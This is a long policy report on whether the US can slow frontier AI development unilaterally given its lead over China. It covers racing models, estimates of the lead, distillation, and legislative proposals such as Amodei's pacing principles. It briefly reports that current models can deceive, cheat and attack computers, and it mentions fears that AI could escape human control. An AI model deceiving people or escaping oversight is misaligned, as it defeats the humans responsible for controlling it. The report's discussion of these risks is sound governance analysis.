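In the stag hunt, a country slows only if it trusts that its rival has done so. That trust is hard to establish because AI companies can keep their best models private for months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the best model gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. In between, either can last.

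Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company can see the other's models only after release. If safety research moves at half the speed of unrestrained development, a company that secretly races for six months builds a three-month lead before its rival can respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing may survive a short delay but collapse under a long one. Embedded evaluators who report on unreleased models would shorten the delay. Information made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see, so a company that expects its rival to catch it has less reason to cheat.

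Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can stop only once and cannot be sure that their rival is rational. When the risk is high, each company wants to stop if the other does, so the problem is one of "coordination, not competition". If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each company would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

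## How much ground would a country lose by regulating alone?

Stopping first is less risky for a country that is months ahead of its rival than for one that is level with it. How quickly a domestic rule shrinks that lead depends on how much it slows the developers it binds, and on whether developers in China can keep up their speed when American ones slow down.

### What rules have cost developers so far

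No government has yet limited the pace of frontier development, so the evidence comes from rules on testing and release. The direct burden of such rules is mostly staff and computing time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from 2025, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, a rule that took 5% of a developer's compute for testing would set it back by eight to 16 days. The post concludes that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That is plausible for testing, but having to wait for a regulator's approval would delay a developer even if it lost no compute.

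China's filing system held up some early chatbots for months. Sheehan answers opponents of regulation by pointing to the progress Chinese developers made afterwards. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind the best American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. By January 2025 DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in value in one day, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

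This does not show that the rules barely slowed Chinese companies, because nobody knows how soon those companies would have caught up without the rules. Later events also suggest that the rules had little to do with changes in the gap between American and Chinese models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from SCSP, an American think tank on technology competition, takes its figures for the gap from Epoch AI's capability index. The gap was roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine that November. Beijing was adding rules throughout, both as the gap narrowed and as it widened. Sheehan attributes the American recovery to capital and compute.

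China's experience is also that of a country behind the frontier. A company that is behind can use a release delay of several months to study the leader's latest model. An American developer at the frontier has no stronger model to study, so the same delay might hurt it more.

Opponents of regulation usually point to Europe, which has strict rules and few frontier companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call it a fallacy that domestic rules give China the lead, and note that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's filing process by the end of 2025. But they concede that Europe illustrates the risk of over-regulation, compounded by limited access to venture capital. The AI Act is hard to blame, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, years after American companies had taken the lead.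 Japan and Canada also lack frontier companies, though they have nothing like the Act. Older European rules on privacy and competition may have discouraged investment, but their effect cannot be separated, in the European case, from that of the capital shortage.

A sudden order can lose a country more ground than steady rules would. The June 2026 order covered only foreign nationals, but it took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that nobody could take away. Graylin and Rosenwasser count the loss of trust as lasting damage. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. But much of that traffic earns little. Closed models took 96% of model revenue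 on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Estimates of the capability lead usually start from Epoch AI's seven-month average. Epoch combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, then measures the time between the release of an American model and the release of a Chinese model that matches it on that score.

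The size of the American lead depends heavily on which date is used for each model. Epoch AI's data give two dates for OpenAI's o3 model: December 20, 2024, when the company announced it, and April 16, 2025, when it released the version that Epoch AI scored. A Chinese model that matched o3 would be nearly four months further behind by the first date than by the second. Because Chinese developers tend to release finished models sooner than American developers do, a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds two months to the American lead, based on its author's personal estimate.

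The scores are uncertain too. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, with a confidence interval of 139.8 to 153.2. That interval includes the scores of both OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Averaging over several years removes some of this noise, but the gap between any two models could be several months wider or narrower than it looks.

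Other 2026 measurements of the gap range from about four to eight months. NDTV reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the institute had put the gap at six to ten months. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks each could complete. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing body, put V4 Pro eight months behind, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to much newer American ones.

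Mozilla published the lowest figure and CAISI the highest, and both have interests that match their results. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI's parent department wants to show American dominance. CAISI also reported that the gap is widening, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it fairly steady. Epoch AI's average of seven months lies between the Mozilla and CAISI figures and covers a longer period, so it is the best single figure for a calculation.

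In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 argues that the gap that matters is the time one country needs to match another's capabilities. Observers often judge it by comparing the newest models on a given day, so the apparent lead changes with release dates. In July 2026 Moonshot claimed that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November the best public American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Newer American models and a change in the index's tests both contributed to that difference.

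### How much of the gap does drafting close?

Chinese developers might be seven months behind because they are nearly as good as their American rivals, or because they are much weaker but get a lot of help. The difference matters for a country that regulates alone, because some of the help would stop if American developers slowed down.

ChinaTalk calls this help "drafting", after the cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Distillation is the best-known form. A follower can also copy methods the leader has already shown to work, or buy training data and practice tasks for less than the leader paid a few months earlier. Followers also benefit from theft and from gossip among researchers.

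Developers behind the leaders can make a lot of progress using only public information. In an essay on how laboratories with little compute keep up, Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies soon released their own.

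The compute needed to reach a given level of capability also falls quickly once somebody has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines estimates of training compute with benchmark scores and finds that the requirement halves about every two months, or every 2.9 months if the same data are averaged differently. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could therefore match the leader's current capability after four halvings, or roughly eight to 12 months.

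The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, made the most careful estimate of what distillation alone contributes. According to ChinaTalk's summary, IFP starts from the finding that the top American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates, from the few experiments available, that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

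Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation that recovers 6.5 months therefore has the same effect as two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. But the time gained per doubling is uncertain. Under Astral Codex Ten's rule of thumb, a sixteenfold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months, and Chinese developers would need even more help to be only seven months behind.

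IFP's result adds up almost too neatly. Compute explains 13 months, distillation recovers 6.5, and the remainder matches the gap that benchmarks show. That leaves nothing for copied methods, cheaper data or Chinese ingenuity. ChinaTalk suspects that all drafting together is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, another Washington organisation, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. IFP's figures also imply a doubling, from 6.5 to 13 months, but the article starts from a gap of only three to six months.

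Evidence on the scale of distillation comes mostly from the American companies. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages collected by five Chinese firms in five months. SCSP cautions that such counts are the provider's allegations and that nobody else has verified them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

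A follower would want these outputs because learning from them takes far less compute than repeating the training that produced them. According to the Hindustan Times, American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. In one study, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, adds that other Chinese developers can save compute too by learning from the first developer's model.

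This evidence does not measure how many months the leading Chinese models gained. A small model's progress on one test is weak evidence about a frontier model, and SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot distinguish a developer's own progress from progress gained through distillation. The IFP estimate is best read as showing that drafting matters a great deal, with half the gap as a rough central figure.

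### What a slowdown would do to the lead

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it is more useful for a country considering a slowdown to ask what the gap would be afterwards. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that are home-grown and those that derive from the United States. This report uses a simple formula to illustrate why the division matters.

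Suppose that both countries normally make one month of progress every month. A share *a* of Chinese progress is independent, and the rest rises and falls with the speed of American developers. An American rule then holds American developers to a fraction *r* of their normal speed for *T* months. Each month they advance by *r*, while Chinese developers advance by *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*. The difference is *a* × (1 − *r*), so over the whole period the lead shrinks by

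*T* × *a* × (1 − *r*).

The table starts from a seven-month American lead.

| Independent share of Chinese progress (*a*) | After a 12-month full stop (*r* = 0) | After 12 months at half speed (*r* = 0.5) | Time at half speed until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China 5 months ahead | US 1 month ahead | 14 months |
| 0.75 | China 2 months ahead | US 2.5 months ahead | 19 months |
| 0.5 | US 1 month ahead | US 4 months ahead | 28 months |
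| 0.25 | US 4 months ahead | US 5.5 months ahead | 56 months |

American developers could run at half speed for a year and still be ahead in every row. But if they started with a lead of only four months, the smallest Epoch AI has recorded, a year at half speed would put China ahead unless *a* were below about two-thirds.

Nobody has measured *a*. IFP's finding that distillation closes half the gap does not imply that *a* is 0.5, because the finding concerns how far behind Chinese models are, while *a* concerns how fast they advance. If American laboratories stopped work, their existing models would still be on sale, and Chinese developers could keep learning from them until they caught up. The independent share would in effect start close to 1 and fall as there was less left to learn.

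Some of what China gets from the United States does not depend on the speed of American research. Smuggled chips, which tilmanr and Schaeffer count among the things China gets from the United States, would keep arriving during a slowdown. IFP estimates that these chips provide about a fifth of China's compute, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

IFP's figures give a range of outcomes for a full halt without guessing *a*. If Chinese developers kept their present speed, they would catch up in seven months. If they had to depend on their own compute as though they had never drafted, they would catch up in 13 months. A 12-month halt would therefore leave China somewhere between five months ahead and one month behind, the same range the formula gives for shares of 1 and 0.5. The end of the range that favours the United States is less likely, since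 Chinese researchers would not forget what they had already learned. On these numbers, a year's halt is a serious gamble, much more so than a moderate slowdown.

### Limits on compute and automated research

Most proposals would restrict the resources developers may use, for example by capping the share of compute that goes into making models more capable, rather than set the pace of development directly. ChinaTalk expects such limits to erase a substantial part of the American lead but not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. By IFP's conversion of compute into time, a developer that had to halve its research compute would fall 3.25 months behind where it would otherwise have been, and one that had to cut it to a quarter would fall 6.5 months behind.

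That loss would happen once. The developer's remaining compute would keep growing as it bought more chips, so after the initial setback it would advance at roughly its old speed. A cap on the absolute amount of compute would be harsher, because buying more chips would not let the developer use more compute.

The strictness of the cap matters more than ChinaTalk's general conclusion suggests. One of the AI Futures Project's options would leave developers only about 5% of their compute for improving capabilities. The research firm SemiAnalysis projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will use about 62% of their combined compute for training by late 2026, with 7% going to the first stage and 55% to later refinement, according to an essay on the American lead by Zilan Qian of the research institute GovAI. Going from 62% to 5% is a twelvefold cut, which at 3.25 months per doubling would set developers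 back nearly 12 months, almost as much as stopping for a year.

That estimate of the loss could be too high, because companies would drop their least useful experiments first, or too low, because they would also discover fewer ways to save compute.

A limit on automated research has a different effect. Suppose AI systems would soon let American laboratories work at twice their normal speed, but a rule forbade this. The laboratories would lose a month of possible progress every month. But if Chinese laboratories were working at normal speed, the American lead would stay the same size instead of growing.

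The calculation changes if Chinese laboratories automate their own research, as Z.ai hopes to, though they would have weaker models and far fewer chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and find better algorithms, and that this effect will strengthen as models do more of the research. If so, an American ban on automating research would remove the part of the American advantage that is about to grow fastest, and the same lead in months would be harder to keep. But the ban would also restrict the activity that Amodei and others consider most dangerous, so a government might reasonably accept that loss.

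### Holding finished models back

ChinaTalk treats a longer wait before release separately, because it delays sales but not research. Chinese developers would also have to wait longer for something new to learn from.

Suppose an American company finishes a model two months before releasing it, and a Chinese rival matches it seven months after release, or nine months after completion. A new rule then delays the release by another six months. A fully independent Chinese developer would still match the model nine months after completion, which is now only one month after release. A developer with no access to American outputs and only its own compute might need 13 months, which is five months after release.

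The real American lead in this example either stays at nine months or grows towards 13, while the lead that customers can see falls from seven months to between one and five. Newspapers would probably report that China had caught up. Officials who judged the lead by public benchmarks might then abandon the rule while it was working.

The main cost is commercial. An American company could not sell its best model for half a year, and a Chinese competitor might offer something similar soon after its release. ChinaTalk accepts that the laboratories would lose revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese companies. The small revenue share of open models on OpenRouter supports that doubt, though customers' habits might change if the newest American product were always eight months old. Lower sales would also leave less money for chips, so a long delay could eventually slow research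 after all.

A release delay has a safety drawback too, because it does nothing about accidents during internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### If Chinese developers need American models less

Moonshot denies that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have disrupted distillation that they link to Moonshot. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company can improve its architecture and also use distillation.

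Chinese laboratories also innovate independently. They lead the world in research on making models more efficient, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, which cites the attention mechanism that DeepSeek developed. The newsletter also reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly in part to avoid trouble with the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, paraphrasing Zhang as saying that copying Claude could close the gap but would rarely lead to overtaking. A laboratory that follows this advice will be slower at first but much less affected by an American slowdown later.

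Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, argued that large companies may need distillation less than start-ups do because they can train on data from their other businesses. But Anthropic later accused Alibaba, itself a large company, and attributes 151 million exchanges to it, more than to any other company.

ChinaTalk responds to the argument from ingenuity that there is no particular reason to expect a laboratory with few chips to find better algorithms faster than one with many. American companies can run more experiments, and Chinese discoveries also spread to them. In congressional testimony in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described Chinese laboratories, particularly the start-ups, as constrained by compute. Efficiency helps them do more with the compute they have, but so far it has not removed the constraint.

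### Agentic coding

The American lead can also be narrower than average in the areas that matter most. Agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision, can help a company build its next model or an attacker break into other people's systems. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers have drawn most on American models in this area and are closest to the American frontier there. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on agentic coding, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February, and Alibaba's larger campaign targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

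A short lead in coding gives a country that limits its own developers less time than the seven-month average. But because Chinese developers depend heavily on American examples in coding, a pause in American coding progress would slow Chinese progress more in coding than in other areas. Which effect is larger depends on whether Chinese models are already good enough at coding to improve themselves without new American examples. Developers can check code by running it, so once they have a competent model they can do a lot of further training on their own.

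### If restrictions on distillation work

American companies began serious efforts to block distillation in the autumn of 2026, hiding more of their models' reasoning and detecting suspicious use more aggressively. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around the measures. ChinaTalk says the measures do less to protect coding ability, because customers have to see the code a model produces.

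Chan told VOA that limits on distillation affect Chinese laboratories first, because they use the data to refine existing models between major releases, while a shortage of compute does more damage to the large training runs behind new flagships. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is already late and may not arrive until early 2027, but Reuters' sources blamed that delay on chip restrictions. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap between Chinese and American models could widen to nine months.

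A crackdown that works would lengthen the lead, but it would also make American restraint less useful for slowing China, because Chinese progress that no longer depended on American models would not slow down with them. In the formula, the starting lead rises towards 13 months and *a* rises towards 1. At those limits, a 12-month full stop would leave the United States one month ahead, the same result as starting with a seven-month lead and half of Chinese progress dependent on American models.

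Chinese models would take time to fall six months further behind after distillation ended, so a government that wants to use the longer lead to slow down has to wait until it has that lead. If American developers stopped for a year immediately after a successful crackdown, while their lead was still seven months, Chinese developers working independently could finish five months ahead. If the American lead were nine months, the Chinese developers would finish three months ahead.

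### How large a lead would be enough?

Anthropic argues that cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to American compute and model outputs could lock in a 12- to 24-month lead. Many people in Washington told Qian that a longer lead would make them more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. Judging by current policy, the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better.

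Qian argues that the obstacle is mostly psychological. Epoch AI's index has consistently shown the United States ahead, yet people keep finding reasons to think China is about to win. Qian calls these reasons the "but China" bundle, and describes three Chinese advantages in the ingredients of AI that are smaller than they look.

Several well-known researchers have returned to China to run laboratories, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and a country short of advanced chips cannot turn spare power into compute. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same material.

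Qian's case is strongest on electricity and data, which would do little for Chinese laboratories during a slowdown of about a year. It is a little weaker on talent. 80,000 Hours reports that a growing share of leading researchers who studied in China are staying there, which would matter over a decade even if it hardly affects the next 12 months.

The other half of the bundle is what China does with AI, which includes selling it, releasing open weights and using it across the economy. People argue that the United States must keep its lead at the frontier because China is ahead in everything else. Anthropic makes a version of this argument, warning that faster adoption could make up for weaker models. But if adoption matters that much, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less, and a rule that shortens that lead does less harm.

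Qian also describes a habit of argument that no measurement can end, because someone who fears losing can always doubt the benchmark or suspect a secret advantage. The suspicion can be reasonable, since a Chinese company could be hiding its best model. But it applies to a lead of 24 months as much as to one of seven, so it gives no reason to expect that officials who refuse to slow down now would agree to it later.

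The lead formula offers one way to answer Qian's question. A government could start with the smallest lead it would accept and add the months of lead that the rule would use up. If it wanted to keep at least three months, thought that three-quarters of Chinese progress was independent and planned to hold its developers to half speed for a year, it would need an initial lead of 7.5 months. The public lead of about seven months is slightly too short, but ChinaTalk's estimate of nine months, which counts models that American companies have not released, would be enough.

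## What can a country do through its own rules?

A government that knows how much of its lead over China it wants to keep could give up the rest for safety, but people in Washington disagree about whether to give up any. Some want to avoid binding rules while China is close behind. Others would regulate regardless of what China does, and still others would regulate only as far as the lead allows. A country could also write a rule that depends on China's conduct, though hardly anyone has tried.

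### Holding back

80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Some Democrats share the worry. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new data centres in March 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called the idea a "surrender flag" to China. Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed.

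Companies have made the same case. In March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" in its response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy (quoted in Abiri). It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws, arguing that burdensome state laws would benefit China. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban.

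OpenAI now worries more about the technology. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits only as they proved their safeguards. But Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, points out that their essay doesn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

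Someone who doubts that AI is safe can still favour holding back on legislation. Companies can revise a voluntary commitment in weeks, whereas Congress may take years to correct a bad law, and by then the US may have lost its lead over China. Trump said that September's White House accord had "a tremendous self-policing aspect".

The accord contains very little that a government could enforce. A former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates binding security agreements with companies, makes this case in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the committee's agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls. A government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove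 that a company broke a commitment worded that way. The companies' only firm promise is to meet regularly and set standards.

Even without a law, the government has intervened in the companies' decisions. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models", according to a description quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In June, a sudden federal order led to Fable 5 going offline worldwide. Defenders of holding back on regulation can argue that a rare emergency order is less burdensome than routine licensing, but that depends on emergencies staying rare. Companies can also plan for a published rule more easily than for a sudden order.

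A government that will not regulate AI before China does, and will not ask China to regulate, has no way to end the wait. In early October Trump rejected calls to work with Beijing on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), although the September summit had produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Regulating regardless of China

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that countries should hold back on regulation because every extra month of speed does more for national security than any oversight could. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he accepts that AI poses real security problems but argues that deregulation could solve them only if a lead gained by deregulating lasts, rules slow innovation so much that removing them is worthwhile, and the country ends up safer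 overall. He rejects all three claims.

Abiri argues that leads in AI don't last, citing the rapid narrowing of the performance gap in 2024 and early 2025. He responds to the concern that rules are costly by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He also argues that a lack of rules makes cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term. Later, models could guide small groups through making and spreading a biological weapon, after governments have dismantled the screening and liability rules that might have stopped them. In the long term, he argues, countries race to deploy AI that none of them can control. Each country that drops its safeguards to get ahead makes the others less safe, which explains the paper's title.

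The argument is weakest on cost. As Abiri notes, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a review he cites finds that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. He adds that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and helped to create Tesla and BYD. But a country's emissions standard applies to every car sold there, including imports, while a limit on training applies only to companies that train there. The comparison is therefore good evidence for a market-access rule but weak evidence for a one-sided limit on the pace of AI development.

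Abiri's point about fast diffusion also weakens his argument, because a criminal blocked by a regulated American model could soon use an unregulated Chinese one. China's reliance on American models partly answers this objection. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes from that reliance that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China.

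The most ambitious bill of this kind would go well beyond what Abiri's evidence supports. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September, would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements. But the sponsors don't describe any condition that would delay the ban or the pause until China agreed.

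*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, uses a broad definition that includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A regulator might apply that to models already on sale. Sanders argues that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. This is persuasive if the danger is certain and close. If it is neither, a one-year halt could let an unregulated Chinese developer take the lead, and the danger would then come from a laboratory that American law cannot reach.

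### Regulating within the lead

Amodei accepts that American companies should slow down, but only up to a point. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that pacing in democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's. If American companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese developers pull ahead. Every safety rule that slows American companies therefore uses up part of the lead.

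Amodei's September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives an outside team, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
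2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break competition law.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can check compliance.

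Amodei thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers now have something to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turns the plan into five principles for legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Parekh describe them in more detail:

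1. Risk assessment. Developers assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Embedded evaluators, modelled on the examiners who work inside banks.
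4. A speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to build its successors.
5. Pacing. An agency can block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not kept up.

In September Amodei had also considered capping the compute that companies spend on capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds, because they let a company go faster by making its models safer. Parekh observes that the testing and pacing principles together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model without showing that disaster was imminent. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm from their carelessness even if they follow the rules.

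Anthropic has started to apply parts of this to itself. It will try waiting 14 days after training a frontier model. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to have time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. More than 100 technical staff are to join the dozens who have already moved to safety work.

Several critics say the plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI argues that its waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that approving models one at a time is bound to fail, because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They say companies might then carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". The AI blogger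 thezvi expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but gave officials little information.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the essay but distrusts its source. Bullock says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was an industry draft from October. The draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities as chief executive. Bullock suggests testing this promise by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic backs it.

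Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a bill like this might get further in 2027. It would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Slowing down and widening the lead

Amodei wants American companies to slow down, and also wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible, to give us the breathing room we need". These aims can be compatible, because a lead also grows when the follower slows down. Amodei would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to rented chips abroad, and act against distillation and the theft of models. According to thezvi's summary, he also argued in November that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

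How much precaution a country can take without losing its lead depends on how quickly delay shrinks that lead. In the formula for the lead, each month of progress that American developers give up shortens the lead by *a* months, where *a* is the independent share of Chinese progress. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If *a* is between 0.5 and 1, a one-year delay shortens the lead by six to 12 months, and a two-year delay shortens it by 12 to 24. A lead of seven to nine months would outlast a one-year delay only if *a* were near the bottom of that range, and it would not outlast a two-year delay. The slowdown that Amodei thinks would do the most good would therefore use up the whole of the present lead, unless China also slows or falls further behind.

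The waiting period slows a laboratory less. If a laboratory works 20% faster with its newest model than with the one before, it loses 18 days of progress by waiting 90 days to use the new model, or a little over a month a year with two new models a year. If the newest model doubled the laboratory's speed, it would lose six months a year under the same rule. The rule would therefore slow a laboratory most once automated research becomes the danger Amodei describes. As with any limit on automated research, how much this shrinks today's lead depends on whether Chinese laboratories speed up too.

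Widening the lead could allow developers to slow down more. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the November rule on chips in overseas data centres would add six months to the lead if the Commerce Department enforces it. That would offset a year of work at half speed, even if Chinese progress were entirely independent of American progress. But the lead would grow slowly, because some of the data centres can keep serving Chinese customers without permission until February 2027, according to VOA, and Chinese laboratories will lose ground only as they train new models.

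The plan also depends on Trump, who rejects half of it. He wants to keep China behind but has been open to selling it Nvidia's H200 chips and, as of September, had not sanctioned companies accused of distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Beijing can respond to harsher measures by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and American data centres use many Chinese components. Washington might therefore adopt the slowdown without the measures meant to offset it, or those measures without the slowdown.

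Amodei's plan leaves open Qian's question of how large a lead would be enough. A law could at least set how much of the lead to give up, for example by allowing a regulator to impose limits that reduce it by up to three months a year. That would let companies plan and give opponents a figure to argue about. The regulator would also need an official estimate of the lead, and current estimates differ by several months.

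The measures that widen the lead also make Amodei's last step harder, because Beijing does not want to stay second. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, however, Salib (2026) sees the threat of restrictions as a way to get Beijing to negotiate.

More fundamentally, Bauschard questions how Amodei can warn that AI may escape human control yet want democracies to have the most powerful AI, which assumes they would still control it. Amodei can answer that pacing makes control possible, but this holds only if companies use some of their lead over China for safety work. If they use all of it to stay ahead, the country ends up with stronger models and no better idea of how to control them.

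### Making the rule conditional

A trigger clause would start, suspend or end a domestic rule depending on what another country does. It spares a country from slowing down alone and can influence the other country's actions.

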